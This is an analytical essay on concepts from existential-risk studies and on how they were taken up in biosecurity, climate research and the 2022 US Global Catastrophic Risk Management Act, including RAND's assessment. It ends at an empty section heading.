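# Concepts from existential-risk studies and their use in other fields

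## Existential-risk studies and what it means for an idea to spread

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of how humanity could die out, or permanently lose most of its potential, and of how to make those outcomes less likely. The worry is much older than the field. Mary Shelley published a novel about the last man alive in 1826, and scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they worried about the consequences of their work. Beard and Torres (2024) trace the field's start as a unified subject to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, their history of the field up to 2020. Earlier authors had mostly written about one danger at a time, but Bostrom grouped nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid strikes and badly programmed superintelligence together as "existential risks".

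Bostrom, then at Yale, complained in *Existential Risks* (2002) that scholars had done more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. James Martin, the donor behind what is now the Oxford Martin School, funded its first three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. When it closed in 2024, the institute claimed a part in the "germination" of existential risk, information hazards and the unilateralist's curse, among other ideas, though the concept of existential risk predates it by three years.

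Other centres followed, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supply after a catastrophe. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found about ten documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60 per cent of the documents. The most prominent works by citations and search relevance are Bostrom's 2002 paper, a 2008 book that he edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

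### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom sorts risks into six kinds by their scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member of that group. People can recover from an endurable outcome or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples them. A life sentence is a terminal risk for one person, and a genocide is a terminal risk for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

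The third scale, probability, affects how much a risk matters but not which of the six boxes it falls into. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best subjective estimate available at the time. The first atomic test therefore counts as an existential risk, because some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, though we now know it could not have. He put the chance that an existential disaster will "do us in" at at least 25 per cent, which he called a subjective opinion.

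Bostrom measured "potential" against posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellects and much longer lives. Only one of his four classes of existential disaster, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches the posthuman stage. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that slowly loses the things we value. A peaceful and comfortable humanity whose technology stalled would therefore have suffered an existential disaster, a case Bostrom lists as "technological arrest".

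Beard and Torres trace this way of thinking to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, which many of the field's founders held. A disaster-management agency seems unlikely to adopt that view. Later definitions are easier for other fields to borrow. Ord's, which Sundaram and Mani (2025) quote beside Bostrom's in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, refers to "the destruction of humanity's long term potential" without specifying what that potential is. Bostrom (2013) also revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, offering a finer one with scope running up to all future generations and severity running from "imperceptible" to "hellish".

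### The wider class: global catastrophic risk

The phrase "global catastrophic risk" came into use with *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which defined it as a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Jehn and colleagues call this definition the most widely cited and perhaps the vaguest. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave humanity able to recover.

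Two of Bostrom's cases show the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one. Suppose a Nazi-style Reich ruled the world for ten years and then fell. That would be an extremely horrible global catastrophe, but not an existential one, since humanity could eventually recover. Now suppose a repressive world government never fell because its surveillance was good enough to defeat every revolt. That would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived and fewer people died than under the Reich, because the loss would be permanent.

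*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser class. This is a weak objection to his labels, since Bostrom wrote that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. But he also described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, so the criticism has more force when applied to his priorities.

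Researchers have not agreed on how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. A web page for the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* said that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would, but it did not set a threshold between them. In 2016 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed the loss of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues raised this to a quarter and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to distinguish events without historical precedent.

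Readers need to know which definition a document uses, because the definitions cover different events. Sundaram and Mani put the deaths from Covid-19 at 7 million, or up to 20 million on higher estimates, so the pandemic may or may not meet the 2008 threshold and falls far short of a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, or 5.4 per cent of the world's population, which meets the 2008 threshold but is also less than a tenth. A single text may also use more than one definition. Sundaram and Mani first treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, then adopt a working definition that limits global catastrophic risks to disasters from which recovery is possible.

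### Four levels of uptake

Uptake here means the use of one of the field's concepts by someone outside it. Counting phrases is a poor way to find it. Jehn and colleagues searched a catalogue of scholarly works for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and kept 1,105 of the 3,437 results. Some of the rest shared too few references with the main body of work, and some used "existential risk" to mean something else, such as a person's illness. The meaning can differ even in related fields. In climate research, Huggel and colleagues (2022) apply the phrase to threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person, a community or a state. "Global catastrophic risk" is a safer search term because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

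What remains after that sifting falls into four levels, which differ in how much of a concept's content the user has taken on.

The lightest form of spread is citation, where an author only mentions the concept. Jehn and colleagues find that many fields take up existential and global catastrophic risk only as a point for discussion. One document in their AI cluster, by Obschonka and Audretsch (2020), must contain one of the two phrases because the search found it, but it is about the opportunities AI creates, such as help with analysing data.

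A field adopts a term when it starts to use the name for its own purposes. In 2017 Schoch-Spana and colleagues introduced "global catastrophic biological risk" to focus researchers on very large biological threats. They adapted the name from "global catastrophic risk" but supplied their own test, which is whether an outbreak could cause a disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control, regardless of whether it would lead to extinction or lost potential.

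Reasoning is harder to borrow, and borrowed reasoning is harder to detect. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, and that institutions and instincts formed by smaller disasters may fail against them. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) analyzed a version of that problem, which he called the "tragedy of the uncommons". He argued that people do not fear what they have never experienced, and that a criminal penalty deters nobody if the crime would destroy the penal system. Research on feeding the world after a global catastrophe may be a second case. Jehn and colleagues say that the foundational texts directly inspired it. But a small group writes most of that research, much of it from an institute devoted to catastrophic risk, so it is doubtful whether the idea has left the field.

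At the fourth level, lawmakers or officials write the concept into a binding rule. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which, as Sundaram and Mani describe it, requires national disaster planning to assess such risks and take account of them. A rule is the most consequential form of uptake but not always the most faithful, because legislators can take the term, define it in their own way and drop the original argument. In that case, Wiener's article reflects more of Bostrom's thinking than the statute does.

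### Coincidence and co-authorship

One difficulty in placing a document on this scale is that an outside field may have reached the same idea independently. In 2000, eleven years before Bostrom's paper on information hazards, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that society limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge because the resulting technologies would be too dangerous. A biologist who argues today for withholding a result may have taken the idea from Bostrom, from Joy or from the ethics of her own discipline, or she may have thought of it herself.

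Writers had also considered the value of future generations before existential-risk studies emerged. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian standpoint, and Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years.

Existential-risk studies also takes ideas from other fields. Disaster researchers have long treated risk as the product of a hazard and people's vulnerability to it, and in 2018 Liu and colleagues applied that formula to existential risk. So when an emergency planner's writing about vulnerability and cascading failures resembles recent existential-risk research, both may have drawn on a common source. A citation is better evidence that the planner borrowed from existential-risk studies, and so is an idea particular to that field, such as the insistence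 that a catastrophe's permanence matters more than its death toll.

The other trap is that a document may use a term because the concept's own authors or funders helped to write it. For example, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned a review from Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the Cambridge centre. Their review opens by observing that these risks are getting more attention in national and international forums, and cites a 2023 report from the United Nations office as a sign of this. That report's lead author, Maxime Stauffer, belongs to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and the two commissioning bodies produced the report in collaboration with that institute and the Cambridge centre. The evidence of outside interest was therefore partly the field's own work.

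The review openly states the collaboration. Outreach was a declared aim from early on. Sandberg writes that the Oxford institute preferred to go directly to policymakers, entrepreneurs and other groups rather than speak only to academics, and he counts helping to direct funding as part of building a field. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive* reports that the institute advised the British Parliament and the United Nations.

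A co-written document is some evidence of uptake, because an agency has to agree to put its name to it. Stronger evidence would be a decision that officials make without the authors' involvement, or a term that stays in use after the collaboration ends. The histories of the field also call for caution, since insiders wrote most of them. Sandberg warns that his own "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

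The table lists the main concepts with their dates, which are needed to guard against coincidence, and their authors' names, which are needed to guard against co-authorship. Each date is that of the journal issue or book. Bostrom wrote, co-wrote or edited the first publication of seven of the eight concepts, and Ord, who was his colleague, wrote the other.

| Concept | In brief | Author and year | First published in |
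|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of potential | Bostrom, 2002 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* |
| Differential technological development | Delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones | Bostrom, 2002 | The same paper |
| Astronomical waste | Value lost if the lives that space settlement could support come late or never | Bostrom, 2003 | *Utilitas* |
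| Global catastrophic risk | Risk of serious harm to civilisation worldwide | Bostrom and Cirkovic (editors), 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press |
| Information hazard | Risk that spreading true information causes or enables harm | Bostrom, 2011 | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* |
| Unilateralist's curse | When any one of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides | Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016 | *Social Epistemology* |
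| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance grow much stronger | Bostrom, 2019 | *Global Policy* |
| Existential security | A condition in which existential risk is low and stays low | Ord, 2020 | *The Precipice* |

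## Catastrophic-risk categories in biology and climate research

Public-health researchers and climate researchers have each defined "global catastrophic risk" in their own way. The biological definition sets no minimum number of deaths, while the best-known climate definition requires the loss of a quarter of humanity.

### Global catastrophic biological risk

*Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana et al., 2017), published in *Health Security*, defines the biological category as events that could lead to a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the joint control of governments and the private sector. If nothing stopped it, such an event would cause great suffering, loss of life and "sustained damage" to governments, economies, relations between countries, social stability or global security.

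A global catastrophic biological risk can involve an agent that emerges in nature, escapes from a laboratory or is released in a deliberate attack. The agent need not infect people; the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security included threats to food supplies among its examples in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017).

The journal printed ten commentaries beside the article, and several found problems with its wording. "Sudden" is probably the weakest element. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues pointed out that a series of smaller outbreaks could add up to a catastrophe, as could a disease that slowly degraded a population's health or genes. A historian interviewed for *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019),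 a study from the same centre, gave a real example of terrible, lasting damage that was not sudden. Syphilis in Hawai'i lowered fertility for many generations and so helped to depopulate the islands.

The term "widespread" has no defined threshold. Influenza specialists call a new virus pandemic once it reaches at least two regions of the world, and Simonsen and Viboud (2017), in *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, wanted a similar threshold for this term. They asked whether a pathogen that devastated one big city, or one country, would qualify.

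Whether a disease can be controlled depends on health systems as well as the pathogen. Palmer and colleagues note that health authorities failed to contain the 2009 H1N1 influenza, partly because they delivered vaccines poorly. Yet that pandemic does not meet the definition of a global catastrophic biological risk, according to ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet*. The harm must also be extraordinary. Officials may be unable to tell in time whether it will be. The first wave of the 1918 influenza, for example, was mild.

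The definition deliberately omits a death count. ContagionLive reports that the definition covers other kinds of harm, such as infertility, and that HIV/AIDS might qualify from some points of view. For readers who know Bostrom's work, a larger omission is permanence, since "sustained" damage can last for years and then end. The definition also leaves out future generations, which some cost-effectiveness estimates for biosecurity depend on.

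### The dispute over a threshold

In 2017, a Johns Hopkins team interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries. It described a global catastrophic risk as something that could affect the whole species or radically change the course of civilisation, then asked each expert what a biological one would be. The experts did not agree. Most named the Black Death or the influenza of 1918, and some added malaria, dengue and HIV/AIDS because these kill millions, though not all at once. One expert set the threshold for an existential event at 5 billion deaths, but thought the number a poor guide to action because an outbreak has to be stopped at 1,000 deaths to keep it from reaching 10,000.

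Experts who worried about engineered pathogens argued that an altered pathogen is more likely than a natural one to cause a permanent loss, because humanity has adapted and moved on after every natural pandemic so far. Permanent loss is Bostrom's criterion, and it leads to a high threshold. Gregory Lewis, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, offered one during the Covid-19 pandemic in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, guessing that a biological event begins to threaten civilisation when it kills about 10 per cent of humanity.

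Lewis's threshold excludes antimicrobial resistance, the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure. In a worst-case model he cites, resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years and cuts world output by 2 to 3.5 per cent. Lewis answers that humanity survived without antibiotics for most of its past. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral duties that uses the Johns Hopkins wording, lists extreme drug resistance across several pathogens as a possible example of the category. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on which regions could withstand a global catastrophe, also sets a lower threshold than Lewis, at "tens to hundreds of millions or more" deaths.

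Lewis uses deaths as a proxy for a threat to humanity's whole future, whereas the Johns Hopkins researchers are concerned with damage to existing societies, so more data on past plagues would not settle their disagreement. Lewis calls his own threshold highly controversial.

### Who uses the biological term

Health-security specialists use the term regularly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, runs a programme under that name, and the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for outbreaks, links its indicators to the 2017 article. Both have ties to the people who introduced the term. According to the Index, the Johns Hopkins centre was a partner in creating it. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the centre's work on the subject. Jaime Yassif, who wrote one of the ten commentaries while at the foundation, later became a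 vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Bostrom's criterion, which is absent from the 2017 definition, returned as the term spread within this circle. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, define the category by severe damage to civilisation, "potentially jeopardizing its long-term survival". The GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19* refers to irreparable damage that undermines civilisation's "long-term potential".

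Evidence of wider use is thinner. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018), a paper in a life-science journal mainly about hazardous publications, cited the 2017 article to support a claim about engineered pandemics. The United States health department lists the article in its online library for emergency planners. Maurizio Barbeschi of the World Health Organization contributed a commentary that placed such risks where biology meets society. These citations and expert opinion do not show that an agency plans around the category. The NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* page still includes "make the case" to governments in its list of tasks.

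Schoch-Spana and colleagues, who introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk", may have slowed its spread by advising advocates in 2019 to use "pandemic" instead. Some interviewees had found the term awkward and hard to translate. It could also divide rich countries from poor ones, because people who use it do not usually have the endemic diseases of the global South in mind. A health ministry that followed the advice would not use the phrase, so searching for it would miss some of the idea's influence.

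The views of the 44 experts suggest that public health has adopted the term but kept its own theory of preparedness, except among specialists close to existential-risk research. Many of the experts did not share Bostrom's doubts about institutions formed by smaller disasters. They held that a catastrophe would require the same staff and systems that handle routine outbreaks. A minority disagreed. One of them compared preparing for a rainy day in Florida with preparing for a major hurricane, and warned that treating catastrophe as routine would deprive it of the planning it deserves.

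### Climate Endgame

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, describe the possibility of climate change causing worldwide societal collapse or human extinction as a "dangerously underexplored topic". Kemp worked at the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but his ten co-authors included established Earth-system scientists such as Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton.

"Climate Endgame" declines to use the standard definition of existential risk, which refers to "long-term human potential." It argues that this phrase is ambiguous and that a society would have to agree on its long-term values to specify it. Researchers can study how people might die in huge numbers without that agreement. The paper therefore defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing at least a quarter of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical systems, within years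 or decades. It defines "global decimation risk" the same way but with a threshold of a tenth, a loss that has historical precedent. The paper describes these thresholds as partly arbitrary rules of thumb.

"Risk" here means the probability of a global catastrophe, so climate change can be a "threat", meaning a plausible and significant contributor to that probability, but not a global catastrophic risk itself. The distinction is useful because warming could raise the chance of catastrophe mainly by making wars or epidemics more likely. Catastrophe is also distinct from "extreme climate change", which means warming of 3 °C or more by 2100.

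"Climate Endgame" uses an argument typical of existential-risk studies to make part of its case for concern. Climate change might be manageable in stable times but prevent humanity from recovering after another disaster, such as a nuclear war. The paper calls this a latent risk. The rest of its case relies more on climate science and economics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, with an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5 °C. The economist Martin Weitzman had already argued that such "fat tails", meaning unlikely but very damaging outcomes, should weigh heavily in policy.

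The research agenda has four parts:

- Long-term states of the Earth under extreme warming, including tipping points. One ice-sheet model finds that about 2 °C of warming would trigger an irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet.
- Routes to mass death and illness through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of extreme or systemic effects.
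- Social fragility, or how a small shock could spread through trade, finance and politics, and how governments' responses could make it worse. An export ban during a food shortage is one example.
- "Integrated catastrophe assessments", which would combine the other work. Modellers could adapt tools built to study the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and test them against standard disaster scenarios.

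The authors also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. None of its fourteen special reports had covered the subject.

### The argument over worst cases

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that they neglect it. About half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent volumes on climate impacts refer to its highest-emissions pathways, which many researchers now consider implausible. *Climate Endgame* maps future heat using a pathway that assumes a coal-dependent world without climate policy in 2100. A more plausible high-emissions pathway leads to 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming, and projected economic damage in that range is about 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person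 more than doubles in most countries.

They also warned that catastrophism has harmed people. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation programmes and to China's one-child policy. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) raised a milder concern. They supported the agenda but feared that it might make people feel hopeless, and they wanted communities to take part in the research.

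In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that emissions on the highest pathways look unlikely. They said temperatures could still reach the levels projected for those pathways if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. They mainly argued that Burgess and colleagues had confused high warming with catastrophe, which could arise in any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and human reactions. If each layer independently had a 99 per cent chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

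That sum is weaker than it looks because it assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause a global catastrophe. If all five had to go wrong, the same figures would give one chance in ten billion, and the truth presumably lies somewhere between. The distinction behind the sum is still sound, and it weakens the objection from scenario counts, because a study may run a model on the highest pathway and report lower crop yields without asking whether a state would fall. Each side's evidence on neglect also comes partly from its own members. Kemp co-wrote one of the counts that found high warming under-studied, and Pielke and Ritchie wrote the work behind the opposing count.

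### What climate assessments use instead

The IPCC was already grading the largest dangers in its own way before Bostrom coined "existential risk", so an IPCC author who worries about irreversibility has not necessarily borrowed from existential-risk studies. Since 2001, IPCC reports have set out five "reasons for concern", one of which is irreversible, large-scale and abrupt change. Assessors rate each one at different levels of warming, without setting a threshold for the number of deaths. In the sixth assessment, they rated all five "high" or "very high" between 2 and 3 °C.

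Later research has mostly compared the two vocabularies. Huggel and colleagues, in *The existential risk space of climate change*, treat global catastrophic risk and the reasons for concern as separate accounts of what is at stake. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* makes a similar comparison with "planetary boundaries", the limits within which Earth-system scientists think humanity can live safely, and finds climate change in both schemes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, takes the IPCC's narrower estimate of climate sensitivity as a sign that catastrophic warming has become less likely, though it stresses the remaining uncertainty, whereas Kemp and colleagues had drawn attention to the tail of the same estimate.

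Climate researchers have been more receptive to the worst-case reasoning than to the term. Burgess and colleagues debated how much attention extreme outcomes deserve without adopting the 25 per cent definition. Much of the reasoning had already appeared in Weitzman's economics and the IPCC's categories. *Climate Endgame* adopted both the term and the reasoning but left out the idea of lost potential.

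### One pandemic under both definitions

Suppose a new virus kills 5 per cent of humanity and the world recovers within a generation. The death toll would be roughly 400 million people today, a share of the population close to the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic.

This pandemic would almost certainly be a global catastrophic biological risk under the Johns Hopkins definition. Simonsen and Viboud judge that the 1918 influenza qualifies even at a death rate of 1 to 2 per cent. The definition requires only that the damage be sustained, so a later recovery would not disqualify the pandemic. Under *Climate Endgame*, the same pandemic is neither a global catastrophe nor a decimation, however badly it disrupts the food supply. It also falls short of Lewis's threshold. The GHS Index sets its threshold "orders of magnitude" above Covid-19, which caused about 15 million excess deaths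 in 2020 and 2021. Read literally, that means at least 100 times as many deaths, or 1.5 billion. This pandemic would fall short of that too, since it would kill about 27 times as many people as Covid-19 did in those years.

The climate definition is stricter in some respects, but it covers slow disasters more clearly. *Climate Endgame* allows for losses over decades, so a crop disease that spread slowly, ruined harvests for thirty years and starved a quarter of the world's people would meet its threshold. It is doubtful whether the same disaster would meet the Johns Hopkins definition, because it would not be sudden.

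## Catastrophic and existential risk in United States law

In December 2022 the United States Congress defined "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" in federal law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act passed as part of a large defence bill, and its main provisions are in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. The Act orders the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess these risks with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and to plan for disasters that would overwhelm normal relief efforts. It places duties only on government departments.

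### The Act's definitions

Under the Act, an existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no minimum number of deaths and did not require the harm to be sudden. A pandemic that killed 5 per cent of humanity would almost certainly qualify.

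Bostrom's definition also covers permanent losses short of extinction, such as his example of an unending world dictatorship. The Act would not class that as an existential catastrophe, nor a collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt. Both might count as global catastrophes, but so would a disaster from which the world recovered in twenty years. Except in the case of extinction, the Act therefore does not distinguish permanent setbacks from terrible but temporary ones, the distinction that mattered most to Bostrom.

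The narrower definition is easier for a government department to use, because officials can plan against extinction without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is. Kemp and colleagues avoided the phrase in their climate paper for much the same reason. The omissions may also make little practical difference, since most of the outcomes that Congress left out are political, such as permanent tyranny, which a disaster agency is poorly suited to prevent.

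The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" loosely, as threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Because of the second "or", a threat to infrastructure alone is enough, and the definition does not require the failure to be global. Read literally, it could cover a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid.

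The examples in the Act are much larger: severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Congress did not name AI. JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) gave AI and engineered pandemics as examples of emerging technologies when they shared news of the Act with others interested in these risks in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*. One of them later confirmed to a reader that they had added these examples themselves.

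A "catastrophic incident" can be smaller still, since the term covers any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". A very severe hurricane could be one. The Act's planning duties concern these incidents, while its assessment duties concern global risks.

### What the Act requires

The Secretary must send a report to four congressional committees within a year of the Act's passage, and again every ten years. Officials from across the government, including the State Department, the Pentagon and NASA, have to contribute to the assessment behind it. The report must include:

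- expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of the most worrying individual threats, with similar estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a full list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years
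- an explanation of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and how further research or resources might help.

The Secretary must also add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans explain how federal agencies should work together. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, for example, covers their work after a disaster that requires several agencies. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophic incident. The strategy must be based on the assumptions that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, state and local governments are barely working, and the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot help much for some other reason.

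Those assumptions are the closest the Act comes to the reasoning of existential-risk studies. Bostrom argued that institutions shaped by smaller disasters may fail in a very large one, and the annex is a plan for what to do after they fail. But legislators could have reached this idea without Bostrom, since American governments have planned for the aftermath of nuclear war since the Cold War.

The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

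### How the bill changed

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the original bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), in June of that year. In July, Representative Mark Green offered nearly the same text in the House as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022).

Supporters mostly based their case on recent disasters. Former national security officials writing in Breaking Defense (2022) cited Covid-19 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine as signs that the government underestimates grave risks. Kaushik (2022), in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, compared the $16 trillion that Covid-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House wanted to help prevent the next pandemic.

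*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, cites the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, for its list of dangers. The citation is direct evidence that the field's work reached the legislators. Neither Kaushik nor the committee used the field's best-known argument, that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would deprive future generations of their lives.

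The bill changed a good deal in six months.

| | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Act as passed, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the report | The President, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
| Frequency | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that would "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation | Events that would "significantly harm or set back" civilisation |
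| Forecast of rising or falling risk | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Experts to consult | Experts on global catastrophic and existential risks, including some from outside government | Experts on each of the listed threats |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Required | Dropped |
| Report on whether the government itself could keep working | Required | Dropped |
| Plan for civilians | A strategy within a year, open to the public | An annex to existing plans, with no deadline and no duty to publish |

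The change of leadership is probably the most important. Under the bill, a representative of the President would have co-chaired a committee of senior officials from the main departments. The Secretary of Homeland Security has the same rank as the other department heads and cannot order them to cooperate. The change came after August, when the Senate committee approved an amended version that added the ten-year cycle and turned the strategy into an annex but still gave the work to the President.

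The Act also leaves out the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, both of whom would have sat on the committee. The intelligence agencies seem more necessary for assessing nuclear war or bioterrorism than most of the bodies that remain on the list.

The change to the consultation rule could reduce the field's influence. The bill would have required the President to consult people who study global catastrophe as a subject. Under the Act, the Secretary could instead consult a volcanologist, a virologist and a nuclear strategist, and nobody from existential-risk studies.

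### The RAND assessment

The first report was due by 23 December 2023. The main public response to that requirement was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from RAND, a research organisation that runs an analysis centre for the Department of Homeland Security. The study examined six threats at the request of FEMA and the department's science directorate. RAND announced it on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

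This may not be the report the Act requires. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described it as the department's own first assessment. Willis and colleagues say only that they expect their work to inform FEMA's response to the Act, and they warn that it does not necessarily reflect the department's official views. The Act does not require publication, so the Secretary may have sent Congress a separate, unpublished report.

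The researchers reviewed unclassified studies of AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each risk, they asked what causes it, what its consequences could be, how it might change in the next decade, and what people could do about it. They sorted the consequences into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

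Willis and colleagues did not rely on deaths alone because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still halt civil society. They also point out a problem with the threshold of 10 million deaths that some researchers use. Cancer kills about that many people every year, and heart and circulatory disease kills more than 20 million, so the threshold only makes sense for new events, not for causes of death that civilisation already lives with.

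They also read "existential risk" more broadly than Congress had. They quote Bostrom's 2002 definition and note that even extinction is hard to define. Some researchers would call humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, and philosophers disagree about whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would still be humanity. The team therefore considered harm to well-being and institutions as well as deaths, which restores part of what the Act left out.

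Willis and colleagues were less accepting of Bostrom's view of priorities, and they designed their framework so that both supporters and opponents of that view could accept it. They explain the utilitarian case for it: perhaps 80 trillion people could still be born, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would do a great deal of good. They also give objections, including the political scientist Joseph Nye's complaint that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one".

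This is a fuller treatment of the field's ideas than anything in the Act, but it is not wholly independent of the field. The researchers thank Jason Matheny of RAND for his advice, and Matheny had written a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction.

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The table gives their main findings for each threat.

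| Threat | Likelihood | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet | An object 3 km across about once in 10 million years | Constant or falling | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
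| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4 °C | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, poor for tipping points |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Constant | Good for regional effects, limited for global ones |

On climate, the assessment is closer to Burgess and colleagues than to *Climate Endgame*. It treats 2 °C of warming as likely, and as catastrophic for some places but not for the world as a whole.

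### The missing estimate

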